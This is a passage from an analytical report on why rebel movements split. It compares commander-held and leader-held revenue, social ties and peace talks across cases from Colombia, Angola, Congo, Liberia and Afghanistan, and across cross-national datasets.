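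That expectation was mostly right. About 7,000 fighters disarmed in 2017. But the First Front, based in the coca-growing department of Guaviare, had announced in mid-2016 that it would not demobilize. The FARC's leaders sent a senior commander known as Gentil Duarte to restore order, but he joined the dissidents. In December 2016 the FARC expelled him and four other commanders, whose areas in the south-east included coca fields, smuggling routes and illegal mines.

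These departures fit the revenue explanation well. The commanders had served for years under the same rules as everyone else, so lack of training cannot explain their choice. Peace was about to end the treasury, tribunals and army that had made membership valuable, while the trafficking routes would remain. Still, other commanders from lucrative areas disarmed. Ideology, fear of being prosecuted or murdered after disarming, and confidence in the leaders could explain why commanders with similar opportunities chose differently.

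The dissidents never rebuilt the old financial system across all their units. In 2019 the FARC's former chief negotiator, Iván Márquez, returned to arms and founded the Segunda Marquetalia, but most dissident fronts did not join him. Duarte's network became the Estado Mayor Central, under the First Front's former commander, known as Iván Mordisco. It split in 2024, when fronts under Alexander Díaz, known as Calarcá, continued talks with the government while those under Mordisco returned to war. Later that year, two regional forces left the Segunda Marquetalia to continue their own negotiations. One, the Comandos de la Frontera, operated in the coca region along the border with Ecuador.

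Mordisco's and Calarcá's men have since fought for control of Guaviare. A clash there in January 2026 killed more than two dozen fighters. Leaders on both sides had served in the same army, learned the same doctrine and used the same insignia, which counts against a simple claim that socialization produces lasting unity. The government's decision to negotiate with some fronts and attack others was the immediate cause of two of these splits, but fronts with their own income could accept the offer to negotiate without needing money from anyone else.

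### Savimbi's diamonds

The National Union for the Total Independence of Angola (UNITA) lost most of its Cold War support from the United States and South Africa in the early 1990s and turned to the alluvial diamonds of the Cuango valley, the resource that should have divided it fastest. Global Witness, a campaigning organization, estimated UNITA's diamond income from 1992 to 1998 at $3.7 billion.

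UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, kept diamond income out of his commanders' hands by controlling the sale of the stones. A United Nations panel that interviewed former UNITA officers reported in 2000 that he personally controlled the diamonds and used them to pay for weapons. Arms dealers brought their own experts to value the packets he offered, until the two sides agreed on a price. An officer who stole diamonds still needed a buyer and a safe way out, and former members said the punishment for theft was execution.

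Savimbi also frightened his closest associates. In 1991 he had Tito Chingunji, UNITA's former representative in Washington, killed along with many of Chingunji's relatives, according to men who later fled. Ethnic and regional loyalty also helped him, since UNITA drew much of its strength from the Ovimbundu of the central highlands. When several UNITA politicians in the capital broke with him in 1998 and won government recognition, few of his field commanders joined them.

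UNITA's chain of command evidently outlived Savimbi, which suggests that fear of him was not the only thing holding the movement together. Government soldiers killed him in February 2002, and his deputy died within days. The surviving generals signed a ceasefire on 4 April, and tens of thousands of UNITA soldiers reported to camps under their officers. However, government forces had captured UNITA's main bases in 1999, sanctions had made diamonds harder to sell, many of its soldiers were starving, and few commanders had a mine to live on. UNITA's orderly end is therefore weak evidence of what its commanders would have done if Savimbi had died in 1996, when the diamond trade was near its height.

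### The CNDP at a village market

Lidow visited territory held by the Congrès National pour la Défense du Peuple (CNDP) in November 2007, three months after the group took the small Congolese town of Kingi. Two soldiers sat in a hut beside the market. Each seller paid about 20 US cents for a place, and charcoal owners paid another 80 cents for each sack bound for government territory. The soldiers bought food from the same women they taxed. Hundreds of people crossed between rebel and government areas every day, but United Nations peacekeepers at the crossing had received only a handful of complaints about CNDP soldiers.

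Lidow uses the CNDP to separate the effects of money and training. Charles Taylor's NPFL had far more money than the CNDP, but only the CNDP protected traders on the roads. Lidow attributes the difference to the CNDP recruits' long training. Soldiers had to report comrades who misbehaved, and officers beat offenders harshly. One soldier in Bunagana was beaten for agreeing to pose for a photograph.

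Besides the border duties at Bunagana, the CNDP's leader, Laurent Nkunda, received an estimated $20,000 to $30,000 a month from the Tutsi elite in Congo and Tutsi living in Rwanda, and Rwanda sent weapons. The case therefore shows that disciplined local taxation can coexist with a central leadership that has money, but not that training would have been enough to keep the movement united without such a leadership. Lidow doubts that it would, and points to Sierra Leone's Revolutionary United Front, which bound recruits together by forcing them to take part in atrocities. Such bonds may strengthen a commander's unit without giving the leader any control over the commander.

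Social ties are a competing explanation that Lidow cannot rule out. Most of the civilians who remained in CNDP territory were Tutsi, like most of the fighters, and could complain through relatives. Many fighters had also served together in an earlier rebel army, which would count as a strong pre-war network in Staniland's scheme. Training may have selected committed men as much as it changed them. A former LURD officer was sure that training changed men, and told Lidow that he could turn a thousand "rebels" into a thousand "soldiers" if he had the time to train them.

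CNDP troops were not always as disciplined as Lidow found them at the markets. In November 2008 they killed about 150 people in the town of Kiwanja, according to Human Rights Watch. Two months later the chief of staff, Bosco Ntaganda, announced that he had replaced Nkunda, and Rwanda arrested Nkunda soon afterwards. Most of the CNDP accepted the change and entered the Congolese army, where its officers kept a separate chain of command. The movement outlasted its leader in this form, but Rwanda had helped to choose his successor, so the case does not show whether training and comradeship alone would have kept it united.

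### How to separate money from ties

Staniland and Lidow could both be right if relationships determine who receives the money and the money later changes the relationships. Founders who trust one another are more likely to set up a common treasury, and commanders who pay into it for ten years come to depend on it. In a movement whose founders trust one another less, commanders are more likely to keep their own income and attract soldiers who depend on them. After a decade, the first movement would have strong ties and leader-held revenue, the second would have weak ties and commander-held revenue, and a researcher could not tell whether the ties or the revenue arrangement came first.

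Useful evidence comes from cases in which commanders' incomes change for reasons unrelated to loyalty. For example, a border closure may send smugglers through one commander's district instead of another's. Suppose both commanders have served equally long, under the same auditors, and are equally close to the leader. If the one who becomes rich starts underpaying or ignoring orders and the other does not, money has an effect of its own. If this happens only among commanders with weak ties to the leader, as Staniland's theory predicts, relationships determine whether money has that effect. If newly rich commanders behave no differently from their colleagues, that is evidence against the revenue explanation.

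The reverse comparison would look at a movement that loses personal ties while its financial system stays the same, for example when a well-connected deputy dies in an accident. If the commanders he recruited then leave, even though the treasury still collects and pays as before, their ties to him mattered independently of income. A battlefield death would be a poorer test, because the defeat that killed him could also have scared them away.

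Either test requires a researcher to record relationships before the shock, which would also answer Christia's objection about hindsight. The economist Chris Blattman, discussing Staniland's work on Kashmir, urged scholars to test precise theories with data from many rebel groups, because most of the best work had been case studies. Account books like those from Anbar could supply some of the data, since they record who paid and how much. But such a test also needs a list of who knew whom before the war, which rebel treasurers had no reason to keep.

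## What comparisons across many rebel groups show

Most of the evidence for the revenue argument so far comes from a few movements, several of them Liberian. Lidow, who did the Liberian fieldwork, also collected data on rebel groups worldwide to see whether the pattern holds elsewhere.

### Seventy-three groups that held territory

*Rebel Abusiveness and Factionalization* (Lidow 2016) introduced the Resources, Abuse, and Factionalization Dataset, which covers 73 groups that controlled territory at some point between 1980 and 2003, with one entry per group per year. Lidow started from an existing list of armed conflicts and left out groups that never held territory, because his theory concerns commanders with their own weapons, fighters and local revenue. This removed most coups and small insurgencies. More than 32% of the groups, or about two dozen, split at some point.

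Three measures matter most for the revenue argument: the leader's direct access to money (leader financing), revenue that subordinates collect (which Lidow calls lootable resources), and the credibility of the leader's promises.

As the theory predicts, groups were less likely to split if their leaders had financing or made credible promises, and more likely to split if they had lootable resources. Peace talks also raised the risk. Lidow calls the association with leader financing strong and the increase in risk associated with lootable resources substantial.

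Seventy-three groups is a small sample for a question with so many possible answers. Suppose commanders held most of the revenue in 36 of them, and 15 of these split, compared with 9 of the other 37. The rates would be 42% and 24%, but a gap that wide would arise by chance more than one time in ten. Yearly entries help with timing, but a movement that keeps the same finances for fifteen years does not provide fifteen independent tests. The dataset also leaves out movements that broke up before capturing territory, so it will understate the effect if local income divides movements early.

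### Whether the money came first

A leader who has already lost control of his commanders cannot make them hand over their revenue. Commanders' control of revenue may therefore be a result of weak central control rather than its cause.

Movements whose commanders keep the revenue can split more often than others even if revenue has no effect on splitting. Suppose there are 100 movements, 50 loosely organized from the start and 50 tightly organized. Half of the loose movements split and a tenth of the tight ones do, regardless of who holds the money. If commanders keep the revenue in 40 of the loose movements and 10 of the tight ones, 42% of the movements with commander-held revenue will split, compared with 18% of the rest.

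Something similar happened with LURD's finances. Lidow (2011) reports in *Predators or Protectors?* that timber companies doubted the movement could protect them, and that its soldiers soon looted property and machinery. All the companies in LURD's territory stopped work. The leadership lacked timber money partly because it could not control its soldiers, and the lack of money made controlling them even harder.

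Lidow found that the identities and motives of rebel groups' patrons were systematically related to both the leader's financing and his credibility, so a split may result more from the patron's choice of leader than from a lack of money.

To reduce the risk of reverse causation, Lidow repeated the analysis using resources that existed before the war as stand-ins for leader financing and lootable resources, and found similar results. In the example of the 100 movements, suppose that half of the loose ones and half of the tight ones happen to operate near river diamonds. Then 30% of the movements near diamonds will split, as will 30% of the others. If real movements near diamonds split at a different rate from the others, looseness unrelated to the diamonds cannot explain the difference.

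Pre-war resources could still divide movements in other ways. The political scientist Jeremy Weinstein argues that valuable resources attract opportunistic recruits, who might desert a leader regardless of who collects the revenue. Diamonds may also attract meddling patrons or rival armies. Rebels partly choose where they fight, so undisciplined commanders may head for the diamond fields. Lidow states that the data cannot identify causal effects, and uses the data to ask whether the theory fits the behaviour of rebel groups better than existing explanations do.

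### What a resource map leaves out

Using data on pre-war resources makes another problem worse, because a map of deposits does not show who collects the money. Lidow defines lootable resources by who collects the revenue, but the hypothesis Lidow set out to test refers to lootable resources "in the rebel group's territory".

Liberia's forests show how much can depend on the difference. Taylor's NPFL at first held all of the country's timber, and logging firms removed hardwood worth an estimated $20 million from its territory in 1992. The Liberia Peace Council, a smaller movement that emerged around that time, later controlled the richest timber areas but never reached an agreement with a timber company. It looted machinery and traded rubber and gold for ammunition. A map would show valuable forest under both movements, but only Taylor had a large timber income. (UNITA's diamonds would mislead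 in a similar way, since Savimbi controlled their sale.)

Such errors can hide a real effect. Suppose a movement's risk of splitting doubles from 20% to 40% when its commanders hold the revenue. Suppose also that commanders hold the revenue in 60% of movements with diamonds and in 40% of those without, where it comes from tolls and market fees. Movements with diamonds will then split 32% of the time and the others 28%. A researcher comparing a few dozen movements would probably not detect that difference, and so would miss the effect of commander-held revenue.

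Data on how rebels earn money are an improvement on maps. *Funding rebellion* (Walsh, Conrad and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Rebel Contraband Dataset, which records whether rebel groups make money from natural resources and crime, and by what methods, such as extortion or smuggling. A comparison of 105 rebel organizations active between 1989 and 2014 using these data found no sign that resource income divides movements. Groups that extorted money from natural resources were less likely to split when the analysis controlled only for characteristics of the groups, but the difference disappeared when it also controlled for features of the conflict.

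This counts against a simple claim that resource wealth breaks up rebel movements. It is weaker evidence about commander-held revenue, because a group whose treasury taxes every mine and a group whose commanders each keep the income from their own mines are coded the same way. If leader-held income unites movements and commander-held income divides them, a variable that combines the two could easily show no effect.

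### Strong leaders and ageing movements

Among older rebel groups, Joo and Mukherjee (2020) found almost the reverse of the revenue argument, which seems to predict that movements with financially independent commanders will split most. Their paper, *Rebel command and control, time, and rebel group splits*, uses data from 1980 to 2014 that include 144 splits, which affected two fifths of the groups. They rated each group's command as highly, moderately or weakly centralized. In weakly centralized groups, commanders manage their own units, choose tactics, recruit fighters and have financial autonomy.

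Between the ages of 15 and about 29 years, a highly centralized group's yearly risk of splitting rose by 52%, while a weakly centralized group's fell by 44%. Splits occurred in roughly 4% of group-years, so a 52% increase would raise an average group's yearly risk from about 4% to 6%. In their first ten years or so, however, highly centralized groups were less likely to split than moderately centralized ones.

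Joo and Mukherjee argue that when a centralized movement fails to win, its senior figures blame the supreme leader, who then uses his control over money, appointments and the army to shut them out, and they leave. In the National Socialist Council of Nagaland, which fought the Indian government, S. S. Khaplang excluded two other senior leaders from decisions and used the movement's resources to win over commanders and soldiers. The two left in 1988 and founded their own organization. Revenue controlled by the leader can therefore contribute to a split when he uses it against his colleagues.

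However, Joo and Mukherjee counted a split only if a top leader led it. The departure of a field commander who took his fighters and kept control of a gold mine would not count, although the revenue argument is about such commanders. Financial autonomy is also only one part of their centralization rating, so its effect cannot be separated from that of shared decision-making.

Their result also fits the earlier inequality, in which a commander who owes his leader little has little reason to leave. They describe one weakly centralized movement, the Movement of Democratic Forces in Casamance, in Senegal, as cohesive for three decades, although its top leaders neither controlled the commanders nor set the movement's goals. By this report's definitions, such a movement is already fragmented, because its commanders are autonomous.

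Joo and Mukherjee checked whether older, loosely organized movements look stable only because the fragile ones had collapsed early. They found that long-lived groups were spread almost evenly across the three levels of centralization. They also tested for reverse causation and found no sign of it. Such tests mainly show whether earlier splits predict later centralization, so they cannot exclude a third factor, such as a patron who influences both.

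### Peace talks, violence and the leader's past

The strongest rival predictor is a peace process. Duursma and Fliervoet examined 1,818 observations from 1975 to 2011, each covering one government and one rebel group in a year of active fighting. Other things being equal, the chance of a split was 0.5% in a year without negotiations and 3.3% in a year with them. When they analyzed the phases of a peace process separately, the risk was highest, at 11.6%, in years when talks continued without producing an agreement. It was 2.9% in years when the parties signed an agreement, and did not increase significantly while the parties were implementing it.

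These percentages depend on few events, since only 29 factions broke away in years of active fighting. Talks also do not start at random, and a leader may negotiate because his movement is already falling apart. Duursma and Fliervoet therefore matched years with talks to similar years without them. After matching, the odds of a split were still about 3.3 times as high in years with talks, down from 6.4 times before matching.

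Peace talks and local revenue may combine to split rebel movements. Negotiations often bring a pause in fighting, which makes it safer for a commander to leave, and a commander who profits from the war has more to lose from peace. If revenue matters, talks should divide movements with rich commanders more often than movements with poor ones. Duursma and Fliervoet call for research on how talks interact with other causes, but they do not measure commanders' income in their own analysis.

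Sexual violence also predicts splits. In the comparison of 105 organizations, groups that had reportedly committed it had a 19% chance of splitting the following year, compared with 3% for other groups, after allowing for other differences. The proposed explanation is that committing such crimes together binds fighters to their unit and its commander, so a senior subordinate who wants to leave can expect whole units to follow him.

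Before adjustment, there were 15 splits in the 118 group-years that followed reported sexual violence and 15 in the 400 that did not. Duursma and Fliervoet found a similar association in their own data, but Joo and Mukherjee found no significant one. Sexual violence may also be a sign that leaders have already lost control, which would create the same reverse-causation problem as with commander-held revenue.

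*One for all state violence and insurgent cohesion* uses data on armed groups between 1946 and 2008 to argue that massive state violence against a movement's civilian supporters makes fragmentation more likely overall. The violence strengthens bonds among immediate comrades but disrupts the wider organization. It might also cut a leader off from his commanders' revenue, so a researcher who looked only at money could mistake an effect of repression for an effect of income.

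Doctor (2019), in *Rebel Leaders and the Management of Rebel Organizations in Armed Intrastate Conflict*, focused on leaders, using data on more than 200 of them between 1989 and 2014. Doctor points out that groups in the same war often differ in cohesion, so the setting cannot fully explain it. According to Duursma and Fliervoet's summary of Doctor's later work, groups were more likely to stay united if their leaders had combat experience and more likely to split if their leaders had political experience.

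Reverse causation is less of a worry here because a split cannot change what a leader did before the war. But movements and patrons choose leaders for their own reasons, as when LURD accepted Sekou Conneh to please Guinea. Doctor describes a split as a vote of no confidence by senior subordinates who doubt that the leader can deliver what he promised. An empty treasury would be one reason for that doubt, which is close to Lidow's idea of credibility.

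### Disobedience that nobody counts

All these researchers study formal splits, so they can miss years of disobedience. In 1993 ULIMO's leaders sent a commander known as Pepper and Salt to Lofa County with a hundred fighters to seize weapons. He stayed there against orders, lived off looting and increased his force almost tenfold. When ULIMO split the next year, he ended up in Kromah's half. A dataset of formal splits would include the 1994 split but not his earlier independence, because it did not lead him to found his own faction.

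Even formal splits can be recorded late. Many datasets list a rebel group only once its fighting with the government causes at least 25 deaths in a year. Duursma and Fliervoet found that only 14 of 53 breakaway groups entered the main conflict dataset in the year they split off, and that the average delay was 3.4 years. The Moro Islamic Liberation Front in the Philippines took 13 years to appear. Duursma and Fliervoet therefore dated each split by the splinter group's founding.

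Listing a splinter group only after its fighting passes a threshold could create a false link between money and splits. If two commanders leave in the same year, the one with a gold mine can buy ammunition and may soon pass the threshold, while the other may never fight enough to be listed. A researcher who relies on such a list will find more splits near gold mines even if commanders elsewhere leave just as often. Joo and Mukherjee avoid this problem by requiring only that a splinter group have a name and an identified leader.

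Satellite images can reveal indiscipline that a count of splits would miss. In *Predators or Protectors?*, Lidow used them to measure farmland in wartime Liberia, reasoning that farmers will not clear forest if they expect soldiers to take the crop. Farmland stayed near pre-war levels in many NPFL areas but fell by up to 66% under LURD. Predicted crop area was more than three times as large at the NPFL's headquarters as it was 100 km away, but 97% smaller at LURD's headquarters than 100 km away.

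LURD's leaders had ordered their men to protect civilians, so the lost farmland is reasonable evidence of disobedience. The method would fail in a movement whose leader ordered the destruction of crops, because obedient soldiers would also cause farmland loss.

The table shows how the main comparisons deal with the three difficulties.

| Comparison | Reverse causation | Autonomy without a split | Who collects the money |
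|---|---|---|---|
| Lidow, 73 groups | Reduced by using pre-war resources | Partly captured by a separate measure of civilian abuse | Central to the theory, but lost when pre-war resources stand in for revenue |
| Joo and Mukherjee, 144 splits | Tested, but a third factor remains possible | Not counted, nor are splits led by field commanders | Only as one part of centralization |
| Duursma and Fliervoet, 1,818 observations | Reduced by matching | Not counted, though splits are dated more accurately | Not measured |
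| Sexual violence, 105 organizations | Reduced by using the previous year's violence | Not counted | Records resource extortion by the group as a whole |
| Doctor, over 200 leaders | Reduced because leaders' experience predates the war | Not counted | Not the subject |

### Recent evidence from Colombia

The closest recent test, *Peace Versus Profit* (Wyer 2024), covers a single country. Wyer studied why rebels returned to roughly half of the territory that the FARC had controlled before its 2016 peace agreement. He argues that opportunities for profit led middle- and low-ranking commanders to set up splinter groups, and calls this "middle-out fragmentation". Joo and Mukherjee's rule would exclude such splits because top leaders did not lead them.

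Wyer's argument supports the view that local profit matters most to commanders below the top. But the FARC's common treasury was disappearing at the time, so the case is better evidence about who rearms after a peace agreement than about what divides a movement still fighting.

As of December 2026, no published comparison across many rebel groups appears to directly measure how much revenue reaches commanders before it reaches the leader. Lidow proposed a suitable measure in 2008, the percentage of a movement's total revenue that its leader controls directly. To use it, researchers would have to estimate that percentage for each movement every year, including the years before any split, when outsiders have the least reason to track who keeps the money.

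## Afghanistan: commanders after the foreign money stopped

For a decade, foreign governments armed and paid the Afghan mujahideen, the guerrillas who fought the Soviet occupation of 1979 to 1989. This support ended abruptly after the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in September 1991 to stop arms deliveries to their Afghan allies from January 1992. Quarrels among the mujahideen were at most a minor reason for the decision, so reverse causation is less of a worry here than in most comparisons of rebel finances. If commanders obey because their leaders control the revenue, Afghan commanders should have become much more independent after January 1992.

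### Weapons by way of Peshawar

The United States and Saudi Arabia paid for most of the mujahideen's aid, but Pakistan's Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI) handed it out. The ISI recognized seven Afghan parties, whose leaders lived in or around Peshawar, Pakistan, and gave them weapons to distribute to commanders inside Afghanistan. A commander who wanted a regular supply of ammunition usually had to join a party. Two of the largest parties were Jamiat-e Islami, led by Burhanuddin Rabbani, and Hizb-e Islami, led by Gulbuddin Hekmatyar, whom the ISI favoured. Outside support for all sides in the war at one point reached $3 billion a year, according to *Warlords into businessmen* (Giustozzi 2005).

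The party leaders controlled this enormous revenue, but it secured less obedience from commanders than one might expect from its size. A commander whose leader gave him too little could offer his men to one of the other six parties. The leaders lived abroad and could seldom check what a commander did with a shipment once it had crossed the border. They could withhold the next delivery but not take back the last one, so a commander with a full arms store could ignore them for a season.

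Many commanders were already autonomous in the 1980s. Ahmad Shah Massoud, Jamiat's best-known commander, negotiated his own truce with the Soviet army in the Panjshir valley in 1983. Esmatullah Muslim, a former army officer from the Achakzai tribe near Kandahar, refused to join any party, so no party leader had any hold over him. *"Tribes" and Warlords in Southern Afghanistan* (Giustozzi and Ullah, 2006) reports that the ISI paid him directly until 1983, then fell out with him over supplies and accused him of stealing weapons. He found a second patron in the Kabul government, which gave him 130 km of the border to guard, and by 1988 he had at least 3,000 men.

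Mullah Nasim Akhundzada of Helmand, in the south-west, is a better example of a commander with local income. He belonged to Harakat-e Inqilab-e Islami, another of the seven parties, and in 1981 he issued a religious ruling permitting farmers to grow opium poppies. Opium income helped him conquer the south of the province. In 1987 he fought a war with Abdul Rahman Khan, whose family competed with his for leadership of the Alizai tribe. Abdul Rahman had joined Hizb-e Islami for protection, so the family feud looked like a conflict between parties. Residents were so desperate that they welcomed Soviet troops as peacemakers. In 1989 Nasim attacked a commander from a third party who had tried to tax the opium trade, and took his territory.

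Nasim's career supports the claim that local income makes a commander independent, but it counts against the idea that commanders stay dependent on a movement when its leaders control ample revenue. He built his opium state while American and Arab aid was still plentiful, and he accepted that aid too. The end of foreign money in 1992 therefore cannot have created Afghan warlordism, though it could have spread it to commanders who had no opium income.

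### Herat, Kandahar and the search for revenue

Giustozzi finds that the parties' hold on their commanders weakened rapidly after the aid faded. Some leaders had hoarded military supplies and sold them on the black market, but they were reluctant to spend the proceeds because they feared losing their leverage later, which left them with little to offer commanders. Civilians were also less willing to contribute once the Soviet army had left, so commanders took customs duties, road tolls, opium taxes and loot.

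The government also lost commanders after its foreign money stopped. Abdul Rashid Dostum led a large Uzbek militia in the north that President Najibullah had paid with Soviet money. He turned against Najibullah in early 1992, within weeks of the end of Soviet aid, and the government fell in April. The timing fits the revenue explanation well, but Dostum also had a political reason to rebel. Najibullah had just tried to replace a Tajik general in the north with a Pashtun, which alarmed non-Pashtun officers.

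Ismail Khan, Jamiat's commander in the western city of Herat, made himself ruler of several provinces and took the title of amir. The best figures for his income come from his second period in power, after 2001, when estimates of Herat's customs revenue ranged from $100 million to $300 million a year. The Los Angeles Times' *In Need?* (2002) describes a worn rope across the road where every truck driver paid duty to Ismail Khan, none of which went to Kabul. Trade was much smaller in the 1990s, and Giustozzi reports that customs revenue then fell far short of the cost of the war.

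Customs revenue made Ismail Khan autonomous, but he did not leave Jamiat. Rabbani, who had become president in 1992, asked little of him, and Massoud flew troops to Herat in 1995 to help defend it against the Taliban. In terms of the earlier inequality, membership still brought him a valuable benefit and required almost nothing of him.

Kandahar, the main city of the south, also lay on a profitable trade route, but several commanders divided the city and none became an amir. Mullah Naqibullah of the Alikozai tribe held the army base, Gul Agha Sherzai of the Barakzai was governor, and others, such as Amir Lalai and Ustad Abdul Haleem, had their own districts and roadblocks. No reliable accounts of their income exist. When the journalist Ahmed Rashid drove the 130 miles from Quetta in Pakistan to Kandahar in 1993, about twenty groups of gunmen stopped him at chains across the road and demanded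 a toll.

Many separate tolls can ruin the trade they tax. Suppose a truckload earns its owner 100. If twenty posts each charged 6, the tolls would total 120, so the trader would stay at home and the gunmen would collect nothing. A single post charging 40 would leave the trader with 60. Kandahar's commanders could all have gained from a joint toll, but each would have had to trust the others to remove their chains from the road.

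Both cities lost the same foreign money, so the loss cannot explain why one man ruled Herat while several shared Kandahar. Giustozzi and Ullah attribute the weakness of warlords in the south to tribal society. A southern commander could lead his own tribe, but other tribes would not accept him, and a khan's clients could desert him overnight if he stopped providing for them. Nasim's brothers, for example, took over smoothly after his assassination and captured Helmand's capital in 1993, but they never won lasting support from other tribes.

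Giustozzi also doubts that revenue was the warlords' main goal, and blames the continuing civil war on their inability to agree on sharing power. Nasim's dealings with the United States support this view. His opium business earned an estimated several million dollars a year, yet he agreed to ban poppy growing in exchange for $2 million in aid. He enforced the ban and was soon assassinated, allegedly by Hizb-e Islami, whose refineries had been buying his opium. Giustozzi and Ullah infer that he kept little of the money and gave much of it to his fighters. But a commander who seeks power still needs money to pay soldiers, so this is better evidence of his motives than of what made him independent.

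### How the Taliban removed the checkpoints

The Taliban began in 1994 as a group of mullahs and religious students around Kandahar, many of whom had fought together in the 1980s. In October they captured the border town of Spin Boldak, and by early November they held Kandahar. Naqibullah, who had the strongest force in the city, did not resist, and some of his men later accused him of taking a bribe from Pakistan. The Taliban took down the chains at the roadblocks, disarmed most of the local gunmen and replaced the many tolls with a single charge. Traders and truck owners, who had been losing money at every roadblock, helped pay for the campaign.

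Giustozzi and Ullah's distinction between warlords and tribal strongmen helps explain why this was so quick. Strongmen, who have armed followers but little military organization, tend to disperse when a serious force attacks them. The Taliban still had to keep their own commanders from putting the chains back up. Their leader, Mullah Mohammad Omar, appointed governors from the centre and often moved them between provinces or to the front, so that few could build a local following.

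Roadblocks were also cleared in 2002 and 2003, after the American invasion had driven the Taliban from power. By then the large warlords had invested in long-distance trade, and roadblocks mostly benefited minor commanders. According to Giustozzi, the large warlords persuaded these commanders to give up their roadblocks while letting them continue to tax land in their villages. Removing checkpoints therefore requires somebody who profits from the whole road and is strong enough to deal with the men along it, with or without religious discipline.

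Staniland, whose book also covers Afghanistan, would look first at the networks an armed group grew out of. Clerical ties gave the Taliban's founders some reason to trust one another across tribal lines that Kandahar's other commanders lacked. The Taliban also received money early, from traders and Pakistan, and most of it went to the leadership. Their first years are therefore poor evidence for whether social ties or central control of money held the movement together.

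After 2001 the Taliban became an insurgency again, and many of their units lived off local taxes. The leadership in Pakistan appointed shadow governors, set up a finance commission, and issued a code of conduct whose 2009 edition banned fighters from forming new groups. A 2012 UN monitoring report put the movement's income at about $400 million a year. The Express Tribune reported that about $275 million of this reached the leadership, and that local units collected and spent or misappropriated the rest.

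The leaders' share was therefore about 69%. This is close to the measure Lidow proposed in the 2008 paper on Liberia and eastern Congo, though it is a rough estimate for a single year. Taxes on the local economy mostly stayed where commanders collected them. The leadership received donations and money extorted from nationwide businesses, such as telephone companies, truckers and drug traffickers. The leaders controlled enough of this other income to reward or punish the men who collected village taxes, so they did not need to take over every village tax.

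### Opium in Helmand and the split of 2015

Helmand produced more opium than any other province, and its drug economy was divided in the same way. Commanders could take a share of the harvest from farmers in their districts, while the finance commission dealt with the larger traffickers. UN monitors warned in 2014 that drugs, extortion, kidnapping and illegal mining were turning the Taliban from a religious movement into a profit-seeking one (The Japan Times, 2014). If the monitors were right, the most serious splits should have appeared where profits were highest.

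The most serious division came in 2015, over who would succeed Mullah Omar. Omar had died in April 2013, but his deputy, Akhtar Mohammad Mansour, hid the death for more than two years and ran the Taliban in his name. When the news came out in July 2015, a small group of senior figures chose Mansour as leader. Omar's son and brother objected at first but accepted him in September. Mullah Mohammad Rasul, a former governor, did not accept him, and in November Rasul's supporters in the western province of Farah declared Rasul leader of a rival organization. One of Rasul's deputies, Mansoor Dadullah, died fighting Mansour's forces in Zabul that month.

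The dissidents complained about the secrecy and the way the group had chosen Mansour, and some accused him of favouring his own Ishaqzai tribe. Rasul was a Noorzai, which probably helped him recruit, but tribe did not decide who stayed. After an American drone killed Mansour in May 2016, Hibatullah Akhundzada, another Noorzai, became leader, and Rasul's faction still did not rejoin the movement.

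Commanders' local income does not explain the split well either. Abdul Qayyum Zakir, a powerful commander from Helmand, the richest opium province, also opposed Mansour's appointment, but he did not found a rival movement and publicly accepted Mansour in 2016. Rasul's men had smuggling routes and some poppy land in the west, but much less than Helmand's commanders. Succession caused the quarrel, but the leader's control of revenue may explain why the split stayed small. Mansour kept control of the central finances throughout the dispute, so a commander who followed Rasul gave up money, supplies and probably his safety. In August 2021 the Taliban entered Kabul as one movement, despite two decades of local taxation.

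### Customs, poppies and mines since 2021

Victory gave the Taliban's leaders a state treasury. According to Dawn's account of a 2024 UN report, officials routinely deposit customs duties and taxes in a single government account, and local groups collect fewer road tolls. The UN Security Council's *Sixteenth report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2025) put domestic revenue in October 2025 at about $349 million, 12% more than a year earlier. Four unnamed sources in Amu TV's *Taliban leader shifts financial authority to Kandahar, bypassing Kabul, sources say* said control of revenue had also moved from the finance ministry to an office under Hibatullah, who lives in Kandahar. If they are right, that change moved control within the leadership without giving commanders any of it.

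The leaders also banned poppy growing in April 2022, and the ban held far better than LURD's ban on diamond mining in Liberia. In 2025 poppies covered 10,200 hectares, more than 95% below the 2022 peak, although an opium field could earn up to 20 times as much as a wheat field. Poppy fields are easy to see, which makes the ban easier to enforce than a ban on diamonds, and the Taliban also had an army to send. Even so, in Badakhshan, the north-eastern province where most of the remaining crop grew, protests in 2025 forced officials to let farmers bring in one more harvest. In a December 2026 statement reported in Khaama Press' *Afghanistan's UN Mission Calls for Inclusive Political Process*, the mission, which opposes the Taliban, cited the latest UN report and referred to a significant increase in cultivation.

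Mining income is much less centralized than customs revenue. A few border posts handle most foreign trade, and a ministry can put its own clerks in each. Gold in Badakhshan and neighbouring Takhar lies in riverbeds and hillsides across many remote valleys. *The Mining Sector in Afghanistan* (Foschini 2025) describes a country divided between areas where the government issues licences and collects taxes and areas where local elites still do. Where the government collects the taxes, a contractor pays about $1,690 a year for each acre of riverbank. One contractor said that under the previous government every commander and soldier had demanded bribes, and that he now paid only for permits.

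After the government fell in 2021, the Taliban commander Ghulam Hussain took over taxation of the Nuraba gold mine in Takhar. He collected a fifth of the gold and shared it with patrons in the Haqqani family, a powerful network within the Taliban leadership. By this report's definitions, this was commander-held revenue with a remittance, but the remittance went to one faction of the leadership rather than the treasury. Such payments can protect a commander from the ministry while deepening rivalries among the leaders above him.

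In late 2022 the governor of Takhar banned gold mining, officially to prevent accidents. Ghulam Hussain eventually had to leave the business, apparently without a rebellion. Afghan companies with Chinese partners then began work on the nearby Samti deposit, a project he had obstructed. Samti is hard to mine by hand and suits heavy machinery. When one large contractor replaces hundreds of small diggings, the government has fewer people to tax and can collect from the company directly, so heavy machinery can shift revenue from commanders to the leadership.

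Residents have often resisted these changes. In January 2025, people in Shahr-e Bozorg district of Badakhshan accused provincial officials of seizing gold-bearing land and giving it to relatives and associates. Taliban forces responded violently to a protest on 3 February. In January 2026, a clash between a mining company's staff and residents of Chah Ab, in Takhar, killed four people, according to RFE/RL's *Taliban Gold Rush Turns Deadly* (2026). Neither case shows a commander leaving the Taliban over money, although such grievances could give a dissident commander supporters.

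### Juma Khan Fateh and the gold of Badakhshan

Juma Khan Fateh, a Tajik Taliban commander from the Darwaz region of Badakhshan, came much closer to breaking away. According to Kurdistan 24's July 2026 Arabic-language report *مناجم الذهب في بدخشان*, he had built his influence around unlicensed gold mining since 2021. The leadership tried to stop the mining and moved him to Zabul, in the far south, as deputy governor. He refused to settle there, turned down senior intelligence posts and lost the Zabul job in June 2026.

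Around the same time, the Taliban replaced the head of Badakhshan's mining department, a local man, with an official from Logar province near Kabul. Sources told Afghanistan International, an exile broadcaster, that the leadership wanted people closer to Kandahar in charge of the mines. Fateh's main rival was Haji Bashir Noorzai, an economic adviser close to Hibatullah.

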